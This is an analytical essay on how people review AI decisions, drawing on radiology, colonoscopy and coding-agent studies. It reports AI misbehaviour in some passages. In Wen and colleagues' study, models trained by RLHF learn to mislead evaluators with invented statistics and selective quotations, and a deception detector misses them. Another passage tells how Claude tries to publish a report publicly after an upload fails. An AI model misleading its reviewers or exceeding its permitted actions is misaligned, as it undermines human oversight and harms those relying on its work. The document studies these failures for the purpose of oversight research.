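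*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strongly AI suggestions can sway reviewers. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
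|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Rarity can't explain these failures, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such reading experiments as a reason to investigate, not as proof of what happens in clinics. It also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

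Reliance on AI may also grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his experiments on different forms of AI assistance. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own reasoning. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

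Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians enough evidence to notice that an AI did not deserve their trust. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

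The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. They gave it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

Part of the problem was that the labels looked right when physicians followed them. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To see that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Anyone who judges an AI by results that their own trust in it has influenced needs to make the same kind of comparison.

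The second experiment used a drug that did nothing. Among both the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and the others, 70% recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the drug at 68 and 47 respectively. We can't attribute all of this to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without AI labels. The gap between the two ratings is a better measure of the labels' effect.

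Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed it had. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. But the physicians misjudged the drug even after 60 outcomes, when they only had to report what had happened. The AI in the experiment was useless throughout, so the results don't measure how many rare errors a reviewer would catch, but they do suggest that a reviewer may be slow to notice when a once accurate system has broken down.

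### Skill without practice

Bainbridge's paper is best known for a different problem, which is that operators of automated systems lose the practice that would prepare them to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave operators to deal with whatever goes wrong, which is usually the hardest part. She observed that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have. By her argument, the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

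This can be measured in colonoscopy, where an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel through a camera and detection software draws a box around anything suspicious. If the software misses a growth, the endoscopist has to find it unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software in some examinations. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Sánchez reports that the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

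That is a relative drop of about a fifth within months. But a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

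| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last after adjustment for differences between patients. Individually, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

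Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might explain why the two results differ. The Polish endoscopists still used the software for some patients while working without it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. People might rely on the software while they have it and recover their old habits once it is gone. If so, reviewers may not recover theirs, because they work beside the AI every day. Neither study followed people for the years over which Bainbridge expected skills to decay, or included trainees who had never worked unaided.

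### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Several of these conditions occur together when people supervise AI agents. An agent that writes software may request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something harmless, and the person answering is usually trying to finish other work. Researchers call the resulting decline in attention *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people review such requests and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect.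 Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second AI system that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
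|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The human check added so little because of the shared errors described in the previous section, and because the testers caught few commands overall. The automated reviewer still let 116 dangerous commands through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions another test in which such systems missed some actions that went too far.

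Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even if individual testers did get worse, we can't tell from the experiment whether they were tired, had come to trust the agent, or had learned that dangerous prompts almost never appear.

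Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated reviewer by default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they were paid to work in a practice environment. A developer might read a deletion command more closely when their own files are at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Ordinary users would have to be much more careful than the testers for the 13.6% figure to be reassuring.

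The post also leaves out how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so we can't calculate whether their overrides were worthwhile. We can make a rough estimate from usage data, which shows that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. Suppose that one command in 100 were dangerous and that users caught 13.6% of these, as the testers did. In 100,000 prompts, they would stop 136 dangerous commands and 2,864 harmless ones. Their catch rate would be 4.7 times their false override rate, far below the break-even ratio of 99. The rejections may still be worthwhile, because refusing a harmless command usually does little harm. On these assumptions, they would do more good than harm if a dangerous command did more than 21 times as much harm as a needless refusal, not counting the time spent on the 97,000 prompts that users approved.

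The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, more than these users do. Users' settings are better evidence. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

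*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code in that file will do. Even a fully attentive reviewer would miss such an error, so paying closer attention is only part of the remedy.

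*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than a decision to trust the agent. Some people who stop approving each action still supervise by watching the agent and stepping in. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

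### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users reject 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work. This suggests that people exercise judgment when a decision is large enough to be worth reading. A plan describes the goal in ordinary language, while a permission prompt may show a line of code whose purpose is clear only from the steps around it.

People should also review plans better than single steps because a plan is more likely to contain an error. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks contain at least one error. A person who reviews whole tasks would therefore encounter errors in about 18% of reviews instead of 1%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. They would also make one twentieth as many decisions.

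But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users accepted, so we don't know the catch rate or the false override rate. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands.

An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the automated reviewer stopped it. The plan would not have listed that step, because Claude only turned to it after the upload failed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that add a second check for this reason or a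 similar one. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code. The second check can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it comes too late for a report that is already public.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

Most of the evidence on missed errors comes from cases that researchers planted. If real errors are rarer and less obvious than planted ones, reviewers should miss an even larger share of them. Evans and colleagues planted enough cancers to roughly triple the number in the radiologists' workload, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. Most ordinary Claude Code sessions probably contain no clearly dangerous command, and the dangerous commands that do occur may look more like routine ones than those in Anthropic's test did.

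Planted errors can also be unusually hard to spot. Some of Evans and colleagues' cancers came from old mammograms that an earlier reader had wrongly passed as healthy, so 30% may be higher than the miss rate for typical cancers. This doesn't explain the difference between miss rates at work and in the laboratory, because radiologists read the same mammograms in both. People may also take less care when nothing is at stake. That concern applies to Anthropic's testers and to Vinas and colleagues' physicians, but hardly to radiologists who believed they were reading real patients' mammograms.

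Planted test cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Airports in many countries project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags to train screeners and check their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also helps people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and showed them the answer each time, whether the added displays came in one block or were spread through the session.

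In a second experiment, participants searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the plants. People seem to have learned from the plants what to look for. An airport whose test images show mostly guns may therefore get good scores, and may even detect more real guns, without learning how many explosives its screeners miss. A company would have the same problem if it tested its reviewers with obvious deletion commands when its agent's real errors were mostly subtle data leaks.

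## How a wrong answer from a strong system convinces its reviewer

A reviewer can read a decision carefully, notice something odd and still accept it, which is often sensible. If a system is right 99 times in 100, most of its odd-looking decisions are right too, and the wrong ones may come with a good argument. More careful reading would catch errors that a tired reviewer overlooks, but far fewer of the errors that look right.

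### The weight of a good track record

Suppose a physician is checking a renewal and the dose looks high for a patient of that age. Suppose also that this sign is ten times as common among the AI's wrong decisions as among its right ones. Before she noticed it, the odds that the AI was right were 99 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, tells her to divide those odds by ten:

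$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{9.9}{1}$$

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. If a physician sees a warning sign in half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, she will see it 5,450 times, and the AI will be right in 4,950 of those cases, or about 91%. Overriding the AI every time she sees the sign would correct 500 decisions and spoil 4,950. If accepting a wrong decision is as harmful as overriding a right one, she should accept all 5,450, including the 500 errors, even though she noticed something wrong with each of those errors.

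The same suspicion has a very different effect with a weaker or a stronger system:

| AI accuracy | Odds that the AI is right | Chance that it is right after 10-to-1 evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 47% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 99% |

With the 99% accurate system, two signs of this strength would just barely justify an override, provided they don't both rest on the same fact.

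The physician can also check the patient's chart or make a phone call before deciding whether to override. A 9% chance of error is nine times the usual rate and may well justify either step. That chance of error also justifies an override if missing an error is more than 9.9 times as harmful as spoiling a correct decision.

This reasoning fails when 99% is the wrong starting point for the case. The invented system from the first section was right in 99.5% of routine cases and 90% of complicated ones. When the same warning sign appears, a routine decision is still 95% likely to be right, but a complicated one is only 47% likely to be. A physician who applies the overall figure to a complicated case will accept a decision that is more likely wrong than right. To avoid this mistake, someone has to measure accuracy separately for each type of case, and the physician has to recognise which type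 she is looking at.

It also fails when conditions change. If a new drug or a software update raises the error rate to 10%, the odds fall to 9 to 1, but a physician who doesn't know this will keep starting from 99 to 1. Her approvals can then hide the change, because if nobody rechecks them, each error she lets through looks like another success. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, since they judged an AI by results that their own trust in it had influenced.

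Facts that the AI never had deserve much more weight. If a patient tells her physician that she is pregnant and this isn't in her chart, that is much stronger evidence than a 10-to-1 sign, because the AI's track record comes mostly from cases with complete charts.

People also defer to advice when they have no track record to judge it by. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled both groups whatever the label, and it misled the non-radiologists more. This fits the arithmetic, because someone who is less sure of their own reading doesn't need to trust an adviser as much before deferring.

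### The errors that remain

Developers find errors through testing and complaints, and then fix the ones they find. An error that looks right to testers and users draws fewer complaints, so it tends to survive longer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of plausible ones, and the AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy mainly because its developers remove obvious errors:

| In 100,000 decisions | Early version | Later version |
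|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 8,000 | 100 |
| Plausible errors | 2,000 | 900 |
| Errors caught | 7,400 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 74% | 18% |
| Errors that pass | 2,600 | 820 |

The catch rate falls by three quarters although the reviewer is as good as before. The later version is still the better one to use, because fewer errors reach people. But if the reviewer also overrides 1% of right decisions, review produces a net gain of 6,500 right decisions with the early version and a net loss of 810 with the later one.

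An organisation can create the same effect by running an automated check before a person's review. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught dangerous commands less often when the automated reviewer had missed them. A person who reviews commands after this check sees only the ones it allowed, so any dangerous command they see is one it missed.

Developers who rely on people's impressions to find a system's errors leave behind the ones that fool people. If they can check answers independently, for example by running a program through thorough tests, they remove plausible errors along with obvious ones.

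### Training on human approval

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Developers have trained many language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Raters can only reward what they believe to be right, so a wrong answer that convinces them scores as well as a right one.

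Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to build a deceptive model. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the work they were judging came from before or after the training.

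| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row of the table, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. The table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a shift in errors toward harder questions can't explain why the models became more convincing. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

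Before training, the model's arguments might support one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, they were more consistent, and they supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One of these wrong programs passed only 27% of a full set of tests. Before training, the model had written a wrong program for the same problem that passed 58% of the full set but was easier to recognise as faulty.

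The training reward in the programming experiment came from two simple tests, not directly from human approval. The researchers chose these tests as a stand-in after watching evaluators write simple tests of their own, and the stand-in agreed with the evaluators' judgments nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from what the training rewarded, and a developer who can check answers properly can avoid much of it. The models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a system from 2026 would mislead a physician.

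Replacing the human raters with AI ones may not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of other systems' answers. When a plausible explanation accompanied an answer, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones, by about 11 percentage points. They had mostly become more willing to accept any answer. Explanations with no specific content made them slightly less willing, so the judges were responding to the explanations' content. One of the strongest models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly reacted to explanations. Still, a developer who trained a model on the other judges' approval would probably also reward plausible explanations for wrong answers.

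### Explanations, length and stated confidence

A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. If a reviewer finds the explanation convincing for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation triples the odds that the answer is right. If both figures are 90%, the odds stay the same. The reviewer can't tell which case applies by reading a single explanation, however carefully.

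Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first entry in its list. The ranges show the difference between cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong.

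| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. Seeing the reasoning also led radiologists to accept more of the AI's correct diagnoses than seeing the diagnosis alone did, but not noticeably more of its wrong ones. This is good evidence that explanations don't always make errors harder to catch.

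Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets a physician find the flaw, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages the search for a sixth. Their own data cast some doubt on the first claim. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 91% if the reasoning was right, so they can't have been rejecting answers just because of faulty steps.

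The comparison also rests on very few errors. GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step format, five in the plain format and seven in the list. Some of these errors may have been easier to spot than others. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all formats or wrong in all of them, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Since GPT-4 was wrong at least a fifth of the time, the radiologists also had much more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing a 99% accurate system.

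*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found a benefit, on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw its answers with explanations from a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. The group with explanations also recovered from the AI's wrong answers more often than any other group, though less than half the time.

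These figures imply that they gave up between about 3% and 13% of the AI's right answers. That is worthwhile when 40% of the answers are wrong. But if people reviewed 100,000 decisions of a 99% accurate AI at the same rates, they would correct at most 500 errors and make more than 3,000 right decisions wrong. So an explanation that helps people improve on a weak AI may not help them improve on a strong one.

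The same study tested stated confidence by showing another group the AI's probabilities. Compared with people who saw only its answers, this group recovered from more of the wrong answers (35.0% instead of 27.5%) but agreed with fewer of the right ones (55.0% instead of 62.5%). Their accuracy was about the same, at 47.0%. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's answers in general, without helping them tell which ones to doubt. Stated probabilities can only help with that if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If a system reports 99% confidence in nearly everything, including its errors, people might instead accept more of its right and wrong answers.

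*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw explanations relied more on the AI's predictions but were no more accurate, because they became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Fewer people beat the AI's own accuracy with persuasive explanations than with neutral explanations or none. People also took longer to decide after reading the persuasive explanations.

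The length of a response also matters. In the experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people were more likely to repeat a language model's wrong answer when its response was short or long than when it was medium-length. Medium-length responses did not make them noticeably less accurate when the model was right. A short response may give people too little to check, and a long one may make the mistake harder to find. But length can't be the only factor, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with the lists as with the step-by-step reasoning, though both were roughly 200 words long.

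### Higher accuracy with more missed errors

Suppose the AI in the running example now adds a well-written explanation to each of its 100,000 decisions. The reviewer's false override rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 10%:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions spoiled | 990 | 198 |
| Errors corrected | 500 | 100 |
| Net loss | 490 | 98 |
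| Errors that pass | 500 | 900 |
| Final accuracy | 98.5% | 98.9% |

The explanations made decisions more accurate on average, but they also led reviewers to let through 400 more of the errors that review is meant to catch. A manager who tracks only accuracy would conclude that the explanations work. If missing an error is more than 1.98 times as harmful as wrongly overriding a correct decision, however, the organisation was better off without them.

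Correct and incorrect overrides both became five times rarer, so the catch rate is still 50 times the false override rate, well below the 99 times needed to break even. The review does less damage only because the reviewer intervenes less. If an explanation were so persuasive that nobody overrode anything, the net loss would fall to zero, but the review would be pointless.

The reviewer in the earlier bell-curve example also overrode less often, but this turned the net loss into a gain because the reviewer demanded stronger evidence and so dropped the weakest suspicions first. In this example, the explanations led the reviewer to drop strong suspicions as well as weak ones.

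### Honest error and deliberate persuasion

In the cases so far, the AI was not trying to persuade the reviewer. When a system makes an honest error, it produces its explanation the same way it would for a right answer. In deliberate persuasion, it chooses arguments for their effect on the reviewer, either because someone instructed it to or because it needs approval to finish a task. The models that Wen and colleagues trained fall somewhere in between, because their training favoured arguments that misled people, though nobody intended this.

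Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training. A tool that catches deliberate deception may therefore miss an AI that has merely learned to sound right.

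*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how well AI can persuade people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, who included professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI shifted their ratings by about 14 points on average and elite debaters by about 8, compared with a chat about something unrelated. When the topic was a donation to charity, AI raised the amount given by 21 pence out of a possible pound, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

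AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to detect false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

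These experiments don't measure how well people review decisions. Participants discussed policies that often had no right answer, and nobody asked them to look for errors. They had no patient record or test results to compare with the AI's claims, and nothing depended on their getting it right. Professional reviewers may be much harder to persuade, but the experiments can't show whether they are, because they give no catch rate or false override rate.

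A physician who spends two minutes on a decision and receives 37 claims in support of it has about three seconds to check each one. The effect on opinions faded from about 13 points to 2 after a median of ten months, but this would do little to prevent wrong approvals, because a reviewer only has to be convinced at the moment they approve the decision.

The track-record calculation is also less reliable when an agent is deliberately trying to persuade its reviewer. The odds of 99 to 1 assume that the next decision resembles the past ones. If an agent has been right in thousands of cases where it had no reason to persuade anyone, that record is a poor guide to a case where it does. Reviewers can still resist. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human maintainer of an open-source software project refused an agent's harmful change. AISI's *Incident Report* adds, however,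 that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

To catch a convincing wrong answer, a reviewer needs evidence that the AI did not select. A physician can open the patient's chart before reading the AI's summary of it, and a programmer can run the code instead of reading the AI's description. An organisation can also withhold the AI's explanations from the reviewer, but the reviewer then loses the ones that would have helped.

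## Whether people add accuracy to an AI that outperforms them

We can't tell from a reviewer's catch rate on planted errors whether the final decisions are better or worse than the AI's own. To find out, researchers have to measure accuracy on the same task for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Many studies leave out the AI-alone measurement. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone, and 85% with the help of an AI that would have got 90% right alone. Without the AI-alone figure, researchers would see a gain of ten points, although letting the physicians decide lowered accuracy by five points compared with using the AI alone.

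### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores typically vary), with a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.23 points if the standard deviation is 1 point.

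| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row is the most relevant to a highly accurate system, and it shows a loss of about half a standard deviation. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something close to human review.

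One experiment in the collection used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for several tasks, two of which came out very differently:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong. People who used it got 17 more right than it did alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. With the hotel reviews, people who used the AI got four fewer right per 100 than it did alone. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This fits both tasks, but the experiment didn't test it. Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI can still help, but the pooled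 losses suggest that few did.

The loss also depended on the kind of work. The effect size *g* was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the positive result could be chance. Results varied much more between experiments than chance would produce, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues expect journals' preference for striking results to favour studies in which people and AI did well together, so it is unlikely to explain the losses.

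### Newer systems and people who learn

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. Someone might hope that a system that can discuss a case would combine better with people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better on average than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

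Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in this newer collection on working with generative AI included a result for the AI alone. We can't tell from the rest whether people improved the AI's results. The 171 may also be unusual, because researchers may be more likely to test AI alone on tasks where it has a chance of doing well.

Berger, Burton and colleagues object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that most experiments give people no chance to get better at using the AI. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that the typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

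People working with AI did better when they had feedback. Compared with the better of people and AI alone, they scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, plausibly because feedback can teach people which explanations to trust. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may also have had easier tasks or other advantages. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

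I doubt that feedback would help as much when someone reviews a 99% accurate system. About three quarters of reviewers would see no errors in 30 decisions, so they would learn only to trust the AI. To see 30 errors, a reviewer would have to review about 3,000 decisions and learn the right answer to each. In the three studies with suitable data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals. Following the AI can, at best, match its accuracy.

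### Permission to adjust

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They received no feedback, because in much real work nobody learns quickly whether a decision was right. For each block of five predictions, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. The researchers chose human estimates within two points of the model's.

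Being able to change a model's estimates made people more willing to use it. Participants who had to submit the estimates unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could change them freely chose it 73% of the time and felt more confident in their predictions.

Participants' changes made the predictions less accurate overall, although the loss was small enough to be due to chance when the estimates came from the model. Participants were also less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, and they tended to make smaller adjustments when they did. This is more worrying, because a manager might hope that people would at least catch the worst mistakes.

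The task may explain part of the result. Participants saw the same nine facts that the model used. If a student did far better or worse than those facts suggested, the model's estimate would be badly wrong but look reasonable, and a participant would have no reason to change it. A teacher who knew the student might have done much better. Sele and Chugunova write in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* that the trade-off between acceptance and accuracy may depend on the reviewer's expertise and on whether the reviewer can see and understand the algorithm's inputs. The participants also had little expertise, and the model was only as good as another person, so the experiment doesn't show how specialists would review a much stronger system.

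### Physicians and current language models

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. But clinicians with AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

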